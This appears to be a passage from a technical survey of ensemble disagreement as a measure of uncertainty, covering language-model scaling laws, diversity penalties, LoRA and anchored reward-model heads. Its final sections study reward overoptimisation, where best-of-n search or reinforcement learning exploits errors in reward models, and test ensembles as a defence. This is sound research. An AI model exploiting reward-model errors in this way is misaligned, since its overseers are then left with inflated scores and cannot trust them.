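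For example, suppose three nodes in a row have labels 0 and 2 at the ends and a prediction $m$ in the middle. The energy is $m^2 + (2-m)^2 = 2 + 2(m-1)^2$, so $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$ and $\lambda$ are both 2. If the members' average energy is 2.5, their variance at the middle node is at most 0.25. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends, $\lambda$ drops to about 0.10, and the same excess of 0.5 over the minimum energy allows a total variance of about 5.

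Chameleon, the dataset with the largest gain in regression, fits this account. Its linked nodes often have different values, so a good network must make different predictions for neighbours, which allows separately trained networks to disagree more.

However, this explanation is incomplete. Message passing tends to produce a low energy but doesn't guarantee one, because the energy also depends on training. The theorem covers only predictions about individual nodes, but ensemble members agreed just as closely on two datasets of molecules, where each prediction is about a whole graph.

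### Falling disagreement in larger networks

Kirsch, in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed that ensemble members disagree less as models grow, and proposed that this happens because a large network itself behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones.

Suppose we train 100 networks with different seeds, and their predictions for some input have a variance of $v$. If we average the predictions in groups of ten, the ten averages have a variance of about $v/10$. A wide network that averages many parts internally would resemble one of these groups, so separately trained wide networks would agree closely. This fits Neal and colleagues' finding that the variance due to the seed shrinks with width.

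To tell whether large models agree because they are right, we need to compare the fall in disagreement with the fall in total error. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, did this for models that predict the next token in a text. A model's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If $E$ is this floor, the members' average loss above it splits into two parts:

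$$\bar L - E = \underbrace{(\bar L - L_{\text{pool}})}_{\text{visible: spread}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{pool}} - E)}_{\text{invisible}}.$$

Pooling the members' predictions removes the part of their loss that is visible as spread. The rest is not visible and remains in the pooled prediction, including the errors that all members make together.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues pool predictions by averaging the members' log probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the results to sum to 1. The spread on a given input then depends only on the members' predictions, so it measures disagreement without labels. If two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to one of two possible outcomes, the spread is $-\ln(2\sqrt{0.9\times0.1}) \approx 0.51$ nats, while the mutual information is 0.37 nats. The two measures are nearly equal when the members' predictions are close.

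They applied this to 72 groups of public models and to small models of their own, mostly on web text from August 2026. The table shows three sizes from Delphi, a family of language models with three seeds per size. Losses are in nats per byte of text, with an assumed floor of 0.334. A small ensemble understates the disagreement of a large one, so Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply the spread of $S$ members by $S/(S-1)$.

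| Weights per model | Average loss above the floor | Visible part | Invisible part | Visible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 447 million | 0.331 | 0.031 | 0.300 | 9.3% |
| 3.4 billion | 0.158 | 0.019 | 0.139 | 12.0% |
| 9.7 billion | 0.113 | 0.016 | 0.096 | 14.4% |

From the smallest of these models to the largest, the visible part of the error (the models' disagreement) roughly halved, and the invisible part (the error they share) fell by two thirds. The larger models were therefore more accurate and agreed more. The invisible part still made up about 86% of the largest models' error.

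We can use this share to estimate the error correlation $r$. In the variance formula for correlated errors, a very large ensemble removes a fraction $1-r$ of a member's error variance. If we treat the visible share as $1-r$, the largest Delphi models have $r \approx 0.86$, and five of them are equivalent to about 1.1 independent models. This estimate is rough because the formula applies to squared error, but with a correlation this high, additional seeds would remove little error.

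Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a power law to each part, with the spread proportional to $N^{-\gamma}$ and the invisible part proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of weights.

| Models | $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | Spread left at ten times the size | Invisible part left at ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 63% | 52% |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 69% | 58% |
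| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.118 | 0.276 | 76% | 53% |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 63% | 47% |
| Own character-level models | 0.082 | 0.170 | 83% | 68% |

Pythia and DataDecide are also public model families with several seeds per size. C4 and Dolma are collections of training text. The Qwen pairs combine models from two generations, so the models in each pair differ in more than the seed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained the character-level models themselves, and these models predict text one byte at a time.

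The invisible part falls faster than the spread in all six rows, but the exponents are less certain. For example, Pythia's $\gamma$ is 0.200 for its three largest seed ensembles and 0.138 when two smaller ones are included. If the laws held up to a trillion weights, the visible share would reach between 13% and 33%, depending on the family, so most of the error would still be invisible. At equal total size, most of the measured ensembles predicted worse than one larger model.

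Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute much of the invisible part of the error to the limited capacity of a model of a given size, but this part also includes errors from shared training data and imperfect training. Their seed ensembles cannot separate these causes, because all members have the same size and learn from the same text.

### How much depends on the loss floor

Nobody knows how predictable text is, so the floor must be estimated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues get a best fit of 0.317 nats per byte by assuming that five families follow power laws with a common floor. Their range is 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the lowest loss that any model they tested achieved on the same text, which the floor cannot exceed.

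The estimated visible share changes considerably within this range. At zero, which would mean that text is perfectly predictable, the trend with size reverses.

| Assumed floor | Visible share, Delphi with 447 million weights | Visible share, Delphi with 9.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

In the public families, the fitted trend reverses at floors between 0.14 and 0.20, which are below the estimated range. The visible share therefore probably grows, but its size and rate of growth are uncertain. Spread falls with model size whatever the floor is, because the floor cancels when one loss is subtracted from another.

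Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether the spread is largest where the members are most wrong. They estimated each member's error on individual passages from its distance to a stronger language model, which stood in for the truth. At the largest sizes in four public families, the spread explained between 27% and 54% of the variation in error, compared with 10% to 27% for the entropy of a single model's prediction. Among the character-level models, entropy did better than the spread at every size.

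This is evidence that disagreement can rank inputs usefully even when it reveals only a small part of the error. However, the test counts any mistake that the members share with the stronger model as correct. For Delphi, that model was a larger Delphi, which probably makes some of the same mistakes.

### Agreement at different stages of training

Separately trained language models can agree because they have learned the same things or, early in training, because they have learned very little. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. It measured the average KL divergence between two seeds' next-token predictions at many points in training and found that the divergence went through four phases.

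1. Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly equal probability.
2. Between steps 16 and 256, the models quickly become more alike. They learn how common each token is and predict these frequencies almost regardless of the preceding text.
3. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the models begin to use the preceding text, and their predictions diverge sharply.
4. After about step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. Larger models do so faster, while the smallest end training about as far apart as they started.

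The models' loss fell almost continuously during training. At step 256 they agreed more than at step 2,000 but predicted worse, because they had all learned the same crude rule. Judging them by agreement alone would have favored the earlier versions. Young's networks agreed for a similar reason, since they all learned to predict 0.5 for a hidden coin toss.

Late in training, agreement between models more often reflects knowledge. Fehlauer and colleagues found that agreement was highest on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and pronouns. It was also high on tokens that the finished models predicted very easily. On rare tokens, however, the models ended up less alike than before training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found a related pattern across model sizes, in which disagreement fell fastest on easy tokens and persisted on hard ones.

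A developer can expect the members of a good language-model ensemble to agree on easy text and disagree more on hard text, except where they have all learned the same wrong answer.

Fehlauer and colleagues used only 4,662 tokens of English text, but they saw broadly the same phases on a test of grammar. The early phases coincide with a planned increase in the learning rate, which may affect their timing. MultiBERT, another family of models, also diverged and then slowly converged, but its saved versions begin too late to show the first two phases.

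### Members that share part of their training

Training five language models from scratch takes five times as much compute as training one. Late branching uses less by training a single model for a while and then continuing it several times, each with the remaining data in a different order. If five members share the first half of training, the total compute equals that of three full runs.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much spread this loses. They branched their character-level models at four points and compared each branch and its parent with two models that had different initial weights and data orders from the start. If the models share training up to point $b$ of a run of length $T$, the share of spread lost is approximately

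$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}.$$

Models that share half their training lose about $0.857 \times 0.5^{0.445} \approx 63\%$ of the spread. The next table compares this law, fitted on recent web text, with the same study's measurements on held-out text of the kind used in training. The measured ranges cover the five model sizes in the fit.

| Share of training in common | Spread lost according to the law | Spread lost as measured |
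|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% | 5–10% |
| 2.5% | 17% | 12–17% |
| 12.5% | 34% | 30–34% |
| 62.5% | 70% | 62–75% |

Sharing the first steps of training loses the most diversity for the computation saved. When the members of a five-member ensemble share the first eighth of training, this saves only 10% of the ensemble's training computation but loses about a third of the spread.

The similarity of the weights depends on shared training in the same way. The correlation between the final weights of a parent and its branch was 0.37 to 0.58 at the earliest branching point and 0.94 to 0.97 at the latest. Fort and colleagues' samples had a similar limitation, because they all came from around the solution that one run had found.

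Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted the law on small models of about 3 to 170 million weights. They trained only one parent per size and one branch at each branching point. At the latest branching point, the loss of spread fell from 75% for the smallest model in the fit to 62% for the largest, so models with billions of weights may retain more spread. When two models share all of their training, the law predicts a loss of 86%, but the true loss is 100%.

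The members of a finetune ensemble share all of their pretraining, but we can't use the law to estimate how much diversity they lose as a result, because the branches continued training on the same kind of text with the same objective, and fine-tuning usually changes both.

Many developers fine-tune language models with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which shares even more between members. It freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns only a correction, the product of two thin matrices $B$ and $A$:

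$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 768 rows and 8 columns, and $A$ has 8 rows and 768 columns, so together they contain 12,288 numbers, or about 2% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so every member starts with exactly the pretrained model's predictions.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained pairs of these LoRA adapters from the latest branching point. The adapters had a quarter to half the spread of branches that updated all the weights from the same point. Since the law gives those full branches about 30% of the spread of independent models, the adapters would have roughly 8% to 15%. Even when the rank was half the width of the network, the adapters had less than half the spread of the full branches.

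The small number of trainable weights may not fully explain the adapters' results. The adapters also used a different learning rate and restarted the optimiser, while the full branches continued from its saved state. Adding a loss term that rewarded disagreement between full branches increased their spread, but mostly by making individual members worse.

### A robot simulator with a shared trunk

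In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) studied a world model of a four-legged robot, a network that predicts how the robot's state will change so that developers can train a controller without the real robot. The published model has an ensemble of five small heads on a shared network, or trunk. Each member of the ensemble consists of one head and the trunk, and has 89% of its weights in common with all the others. The developers lower the controller's reward where the heads disagree, to keep it away from states in which the simulation is unreliable.

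Singh also trained ensembles of separate networks and compared their prediction error with their spread, the standard deviation between the members' predictions. After 100 simulated steps, or two seconds, the ratio of error to spread was lower by a factor of 2.0 for separate networks than for heads on a shared trunk. That result comes from only four held-out stretches of movement. On twenty stretches, the factor was 1.8.

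The separate networks were still overconfident. On one-step predictions, their average squared error was 2.6 times what their spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for the shared trunk. Singh also let each member continue from its own predictions for 100 steps and counted how often the true value was within one standard deviation of the average prediction. For a well-calibrated bell curve, this should happen 68% of the time. On the four stretches, it happened 60% of the time with separate networks and 46% with a shared trunk. On the twenty stretches, the rates were 48% and 42%, although the separate ensembles there had only three members.

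Sharing may not explain the whole difference, because the five separate networks also had 3.5 times as many weights in total and saw the data in different orders. When Singh made the ensembles equal in size, separate networks again did better by a factor of 1.8, but the test had too little data to confirm a gain of that size. All the data came from ten 20-second recordings of one robot with one gait.

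The published model was overconfident, but its disagreement ranked its predictions by error well. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over 100 steps, although its developers may have trained it on the same recordings. Multiplying the spread by a single constant would not correct its scale at every step, because the necessary factor was 6.6 after one step and 42 after 368.

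## Experiments on whether more diversity improves an ensemble

If separately trained members end up too alike, a developer can change their training so they disagree more, but this usually makes them less accurate. The pooled loss is the members' average loss minus their spread, so the ensemble improves only if the spread grows by more than the average loss does.

### Rewarding disagreement in the loss

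A diversity penalty is a term in the training loss that penalises members for agreeing. The developer trains the members together and subtracts a multiple of their spread from their average loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \bar L - \lambda\,(\bar L - L_{\text{pool}}) = (1-\lambda)\,\bar L + \lambda L_{\text{pool}}.$$

Here $\bar L$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{pool}}$ is the loss of their pooled prediction. With $\lambda=0$, each member trains as usual. With $\lambda=1$, only the pooled loss matters, so a member can predict poorly if the others compensate. A negative $\lambda$ discourages disagreement.

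In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers to test this loss and three variants that measure disagreement differently, one of them by mutual information. Each ensemble had four members with the same architecture, or three on ImageNet. The small networks included ResNet-8, and the large ones ResNet-18 and DenseNet.

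| Change to the loss | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages disagreement | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 got worse, 29% did not change significantly |
| Discourages disagreement | 56% of 82 got worse, 40% did not change, 4% improved | 74% of 149 did about as well or better |

These percentages depend on which values of $\lambda$ the experiment included, since a large enough reward for disagreement could damage any ensemble. The difference between small and large networks is more informative. On ImageNet, ensembles of ResNet-18 were 71.5% accurate with ordinary training, 71.1% with $\lambda=0.5$ and 70.2% with $\lambda=0.9$. Discouraging disagreement slightly, with $\lambda=-0.1$, gave 71.4%.

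### Why the penalty hurts confident classifiers

Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to predictions that are already confident and correct, which make up most of a large classifier's output. Suppose two members each give the correct class a probability of 0.99. A probability cannot exceed 1, so they can disagree noticeably only if one of them becomes less confident. If one drops to 0.79, the members' average loss rises by 0.113 nats but their spread rises by only 0.006, so the pooled prediction gets worse.

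On a harder image, both members might give the correct class a probability of 0.5. If they move apart to 0.7 and 0.3, the pooled prediction stays at 0.5, and the average loss and the spread both rise by 0.087. Small networks make more uncertain predictions like these, so disagreement harms their ensembles less and leaves more errors for averaging to correct.

A penalty that increased disagreement only on images the ensemble would get wrong would avoid the problem, but nobody can tell during training which images those will be. When Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which their penalty had raised disagreement most, they found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly.

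Two further experiments fit this explanation. Large regression networks can benefit from a diversity penalty, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The penalty did less harm to classifiers trained with label smoothing, a method that discourages near-certain predictions. It is unclear whether network size matters in itself or only because large networks are more accurate and confident.

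Members with different architectures can disagree more without being less accurate. Abe and colleagues formed 1,477 mixed ensembles of four networks with similar performance, drawn from a pool of 31 CIFAR-10 and 92 ImageNet architectures. For a given average member loss, mixed ensembles generally did slightly better than ensembles with a single architecture. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the best individual networks, which disagreed very little. Among random forests, by contrast, the most diverse forest performed best.

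A developer picking four image classifiers from such a pool should therefore start with the most accurate ones and use differences in architecture to choose between similarly accurate candidates. This advice concerns the quality of the combined prediction, not how well disagreement among the classifiers predicts errors.

### A diversity penalty for language models

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether a penalty could restore the spread that language models lose by sharing part of their training. They used late branching, splitting the model into two copies 62.5% of the way through the run. One copy continued as usual, and the other was rewarded for disagreeing with the first copy's current predictions, with the reward scaled so that $\lambda=1$ again amounts to minimising the pooled loss. The table gives losses for models with 2.8 million weights, in thousandths of a bit per byte of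 text.

| Pair | Average loss of members | Spread | Loss of pooled prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared training, no penalty | 1,542.1 | 7.5 | 1,534.6 |
| Shared training, $\lambda=0.25$ | 1,543.2 | 8.9 | 1,534.2 |
| Shared training, $\lambda=0.5$ | 1,544.7 | 11.0 | 1,533.7 |
| Shared training, $\lambda=1$ | 1,554.4 | 20.4 | 1,534.0 |
| Different seeds from the start | 1,542.1 | 30.3 | 1,511.8 |

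With $\lambda=1$, the pair had two thirds of the spread of the independently trained pair but only 3% of its improvement in pooled loss. The independent models disagreed more without being individually worse, whereas the penalty created disagreement mainly by making the members less accurate.

Larger models gave similar results. Across four sizes, up to 51 million weights, setting $\lambda=1$ multiplied the spread by 2.3 to 2.7, but the members got worse by enough to cancel 93% to 106% of the added spread. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged the models' probabilities instead of their log probabilities, the penalty made the pooled prediction worse at every size.

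The experiment had only one pair per size at $\lambda=1$, and it applied the penalty to one member, starting late. It is good evidence that such a penalty cannot replace independent training, but weaker evidence about a penalty applied to both members from the start.

### Anchoring small heads to their starting weights

Building a reward-model ensemble from small scoring heads on one frozen language model takes little compute, but the heads can easily become almost identical. If each head is linear, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex, so heads with different starting weights tend towards the same solution. Ordinary weight decay also draws the heads together by pulling all their weights towards zero.

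Anchoring pulls each head towards its own random starting weights instead. *RewardUQ* uses this loss for head $k$, where $\theta_k$ is the vector of its $d$ weights and $\theta_k^0$ is their starting value:

$$\mathcal{L}_k = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}(\theta_k) + \frac{\kappa}{d}\,\lVert \theta_k-\theta_k^0\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_k(x_i,y_i^+)+r_k(x_i,y_i^-)\big)^2.$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over $n$ comparisons, in which people preferred $y_i^+$ to $y_i^-$. The second is the anchor, with strength $\kappa$. The third is the penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used to remove arbitrary offsets between members' scores.

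The two-weight model, trained on the labels 0 and 2 at input $(1,0)$, shows what anchored disagreement measures. Suppose its weights again start with variance $a^2$, and we minimise the average squared error plus $\kappa$ times the squared distance of each weight from its start. The first weight then ends at

$$w_1 = \frac{1+\kappa w_1^0}{1+\kappa},$$

and the second stays where it began. The variance between members is $a^2\kappa^2/(1+\kappa)^2$ at $(1,0)$ and $a^2$ at $(0,1)$. With $\kappa=0.1$, disagreement is 121 times as large at the input missing from the data, whatever the value of $a$. In this model, anchored disagreement therefore ranks the two inputs correctly by how well the data cover them, but its size still depends on the starting scale the developer chose.

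Neither variance depends on the number of examples. Because the loss is an average, two million examples at $(1,0)$ would leave as much disagreement as two with the same mean label. A Bayesian's uncertainty there would fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Dividing $\kappa$ by that number would make the variance fall too fast, in inverse proportion to the number's square, because all members would still learn from the same noisy labels. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* therefore combines random priors with the bootstrap in its linear analysis.

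Real reward heads usually have a hidden layer, so even the ranking may fail. The heads also normally give similar scores to answers that the frozen model represents almost identically, even if the answers differ in quality.

### How anchored heads compare with other methods

*RewardUQ* compared anchored heads with an ensemble of LoRA adapters trained with the same anchored loss, dropout in a single fine-tuned language model, and a Bayesian linear head. The Bayesian head calculates uncertainty from how well the training comparisons cover the direction of an answer's representation. In a direction with no data, its uncertainty depends on the prior variance, which the developer also has to choose.

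Each method gave every answer a score and an interval around it. *RewardUQ* counted a preference as confident if the two answers' intervals did not overlap. With $T$ correct and $F$ incorrect preferences, of which $C_T$ and $C_F$ were confident, its main score was

$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F} - \frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}.$$

For example, a method might get 800 of 1,000 comparisons right and 200 wrong, and be confident in 400 of the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. Its score would be about $0.48-0.11=0.37$. The score rises with confidence in correct preferences and falls with confidence in wrong ones.

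No method was best throughout, and the starting model mattered more than the kind of ensemble. Anchored heads on Qwen 3, a general-purpose language model, did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout. Heads did much better on a version of Qwen 3 that its developers had already fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The Bayesian linear head had the best score in most settings, but anchored heads beat it after training on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons.

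The main comparison does not isolate the effect of anchoring, because it has no matching ensemble without the anchor. The calibration results also do not show that the starting scale was right. In tests with two sizes of Qwen 3, the bounds on preference probabilities had average errors below 0.01 for every method. But this measure penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so very wide intervals can also have low errors. *RewardUQ* also used calibration limits when choosing the settings for each method.

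### Using the heads' disagreement to choose labels

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested whether disagreement among small heads on a frozen model is useful for collecting preference data. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, and a selection rule chose two of them for a language-model judge to compare. The researchers then trained a new reward model on this data and separately fine-tuned a language model on it. The table shows the gains over the starting model. For the fine-tuned model, these are averages over four benchmarks.

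| Rule for choosing two answers | Gain of fine-tuned model | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Judge's highest and lowest scores | 0.111 | 0.318 |

For fine-tuning, choosing by uncertainty alone was worse than choosing at random. For reward models, it was 0.019 better, just under the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Comparisons between similarly good answers can be very uncertain but give a weak training signal, so this result does not mean the uncertainty estimates were wrong.

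The successful rule combined the heads' average scores with their disagreement to find pairs that might differ greatly in quality. The judge's scores gave similar gains without using disagreement, although the judge had to score all 30 answers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from large differences in quality. Testing a rule based only on the heads' average scores would help show how much their disagreement adds.

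### Replacing the ensemble with one larger network

A developer could also use the computation for one larger model. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argue that a suitable single network can reproduce an ensemble's benefits, including its uncertainty estimates and its performance on altered data.

Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. They used the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. Both the ensemble and the wider network scored about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set. The researchers then calculated how much each improved on a single ResNet-18 for every image. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so the ensemble and the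 wider network helped on largely the same images.

For the Brier score, the ensemble's gain over its average member equals the variance between members. Abe and colleagues conclude that disagreement between members indicates roughly how much a larger network would improve a prediction. If so, disagreement would be a useful measure of what the current members have not learned, but a larger network could achieve the same improvement directly.

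In a second experiment, Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images once we know how uncertain the individual members are. They trained five seeds of each architecture, with ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Members disagreed more on altered or newly collected images than on the original test images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was nearly the same on both kinds of data. The remaining differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

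These altered datasets contained the same classes as the training data, so the result does not directly contradict Hofman and colleagues' finding that their ensemble beat a single network at detecting images of a kind absent from training. In the hospital example, blurred human X-rays correspond to the data Abe and colleagues used, while an X-ray of a dog's leg is closer to what Hofman and colleagues tested.

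Ensembles were also about as accurate on altered images as single networks with the same accuracy on ordinary images. Abe and colleagues plotted accuracy on ordinary test images against accuracy on altered ones for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. Ensembles followed the same trend as single networks, even when they mixed architectures.

The paper matched ensembles with single networks that performed equally well, but did not require them to use equal compute. It still describes ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, since training one larger network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

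### When several language models could beat a larger one

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that ensembles become more competitive as models grow. An ensemble has a lower loss than a larger model if its spread exceeds the larger model's improvement over the average member:

$$\bar L-L_{\text{pool}} > \bar L-L_{\text{big}}.$$

Suppose $S$ members have $N$ weights each and the larger model has $SN$, with the same training text for all. If the loss that depends on size is $aN^{-\eta}$ and the spread of a very large ensemble is $cN^{-\gamma}$, the condition becomes

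$$\left(1-\frac{1}{S}\right)cN^{-\gamma} > a\,(1-S^{-\eta})\,N^{-\eta}.$$

Rearranging gives the crossover size:

$$N > \left[\frac{a(1-S^{-\eta})}{c(1-1/S)}\right]^{1/(\eta-\gamma)}.$$

When $\eta$ is greater than $\gamma$, the benefit of a larger model shrinks faster than the spread, so the ensemble eventually does better. The laws cannot both hold at every size, because the spread would eventually exceed the total error, but the ensemble can overtake the larger model before that point. With Pythia's fitted $\eta$ of 0.191, two models outperform one of twice the size once the visible share of the error exceeds about 25%. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extrapolate a share of only 12% to 23% for Pythia at a trillion weights.

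Their direct estimate of Pythia's crossover is between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion weights per member. The estimate is 20 billion to 750 billion for DataDecide models trained on C4, with equal training computation instead of equal data. Both ranges reflect only uncertainty about the loss floor, so the full uncertainty is greater.

Most of the measured ensembles still performed worse than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. The character-level models, all trained on the same amount of text, are an example.

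| Three models pooled | Loss, nats per byte | One model | Loss, nats per byte | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million weights each | 0.918 | 21.4 million weights | 0.859 | 0.058 |
| 50.7 million weights each | 0.795 | 170.3 million weights | 0.764 | 0.031 |

The single model has 11% to 12% more weights than the three ensemble members combined, which accounts for a little of the gap. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues interpolated the losses of the 50.7-million-weight models between two points in training.

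One exception was a pair of DataDecide models with 371 million weights each, which had a loss of 0.5594, compared with 0.5650 for one model with 759 million weights and the same amount of training text. The pair tied with a 598-million-weight model that used more text and about the same total computation as the pair. The models were at different stages of their learning-rate schedules, so this is not a clean comparison of the two strategies. Ensembles won more often on specialised text such as chess games, music notation and mathematical proofs, where the spread was several times as large.

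These comparisons measure prediction loss for a given amount of compute, but Abe and colleagues also questioned whether disagreement adds information about uncertainty. The largest models in four public families provide some evidence that it does, since disagreement among ensemble members predicted errors better than one member's entropy did. A linear probe trained on one member's internal activations did worse than both, but it was trained on only 1,536 text positions. Neither test measured how well a larger model's uncertainty would have predicted the errors.

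## Reward models that differ by seed, tested under optimisation

Optimisation selects answers that the reward model scores highly, so it favours those the model overrates. Held-out accuracy doesn't measure this effect, because the test answers weren't selected by score. A rare kind of overrated answer may never appear in a test set of 2,000 comparisons, but a large search would probably find it. Reinforcement learning is an even harder test because it also moves the answers away from those in the preference data.

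Held-out results are therefore a poor guide to how a reward model will behave under optimisation. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The one with the worst validation loss did not suffer from overoptimisation, while others with better losses did. The benefit of an ensemble also has to be measured by experiment. It can't be predicted from the bound on best-of-$n$ overstatement, because nobody knows in advance how strongly the members' errors correlate or how large the rare errors are.

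### A test with a synthetic truth

Measuring whether true quality falls while the score rises requires judging millions of answers, which is too many for people. Coste and colleagues (2023) instead used a "gold" reward model with 7 billion weights as a stand-in for true quality. They used it to label the better answer in pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion weights, on these labels. Finally, they used the gold model to score the answers produced by optimising against the small models.

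Coste and colleagues also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between annotators. All five members of an ensemble learned from the same wrong labels.

Without label noise, choosing the best of up to 12,500 answers with an ensemble gave a final gold score up to about 30% higher than choosing with a single reward model. With label noise, the score was up to about 75% higher. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. The win rate, the share of prompts on which the ensemble's answer beat a single model's answer, is easier to interpret. The table gives win rates, in percent, for reward models trained on noisy labels. A rate of 50% would mean no improvement.

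| Weights per reward model | Optimisation method | Mean of five | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | best-of-12,500 | 57.7 | 61.3 |
| 44 million | best-of-12,500 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| 1.3 billion | best-of-12,500 | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| 7 million | reinforcement learning | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| 1.3 billion | reinforcement learning | 56.2 | 63.1 |

In best-of-$n$ sampling, taking the mean gave most of the benefit. With noisy labels, however, the gold score of the 44-million-weight ensemble started to fall when it used the mean, but not when it used either conservative rule (the variance penalty or taking the lowest score). In reinforcement learning, the variance penalty did clearly better than the mean.

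Disagreement between members may explain this. When the policy maximised the members' mean reward, the variance between members grew almost threefold during training without label noise and about 2.5-fold with it, as the policy moved towards answers that some members overrated and others did not. With noisy labels and a variance penalty, the variance grew by only about 20%.

The conservative rules eliminated overoptimisation in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01), but not on their own. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that the policy's final quality suffered. Increasing the ensemble from three members to four helped noticeably, and a fifth usually added little.

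These are good results for members that shared all their pretraining. But the set-up excludes an important kind of error, where a bias in the labels pushes all members in the same direction. The gold model both supplied the labels and graded the results, so if it scored long answers higher, long answers counted as better by definition. Reversing labels at random doesn't introduce such a bias, as a habit shared by human annotators would.

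### Twenty-five reward models for each task

Eisenstein and colleagues, also in 2023, used human preference data and varied the seed in both pretraining and fine-tuning. They pretrained five copies each of T5-base (220 million weights), T5-large (770 million) and T5-XL (3 billion). They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models of each size for every task.

The policy's three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles. For the news summaries, the reward model scored whether the summary was factually consistent with the article.

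The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. At the XL size, their average accuracy was 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on assistant answers and 91.3% on factual consistency, and the standard deviation between models was at most 0.8 points.

The reward models differed much more on optimised outputs. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries of a Reddit post, then scored that summary with the other models of the same size. The table shows the average scores.

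| Size | Average of all summaries | Choice, scored by the model that made it | Scored by models with the same pretraining | Scored by models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 1.71 |
| Large | 0.79 | 2.91 | 2.74 | 2.35 |
| XL | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

At the XL size, the reward model that made the choice scored its choice 0.25 points higher than models from the same pretraining run did, and 0.53 points higher than models from other runs did. Comparing models within a single pretraining run therefore reveals about half of the overstatement that comparing across runs reveals. At the two smaller sizes, it reveals less than a third. The fine-tuning seed evidently matters more in the largest models, but it never accounts for all of the difference.

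The true overstatement may be larger than even 0.53. If all 25 models overrate long summaries, that error raises every score in the table and cancels out of the differences between scores.

The models' choices also depended on pretraining. Given the same 16 Reddit summaries, two XL models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% of the time if they did not. Random choices would agree about 6% of the time. During reinforcement learning on this task, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs became less similar, particularly when the KL penalty was weak and the models came from different pretraining runs.

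### Why scores need a common zero

Bradley–Terry training leaves an arbitrary constant in each member's scores. These constants don't affect which answer has the highest mean score, but they can change which answer ranks first under other rules for combining the scores.

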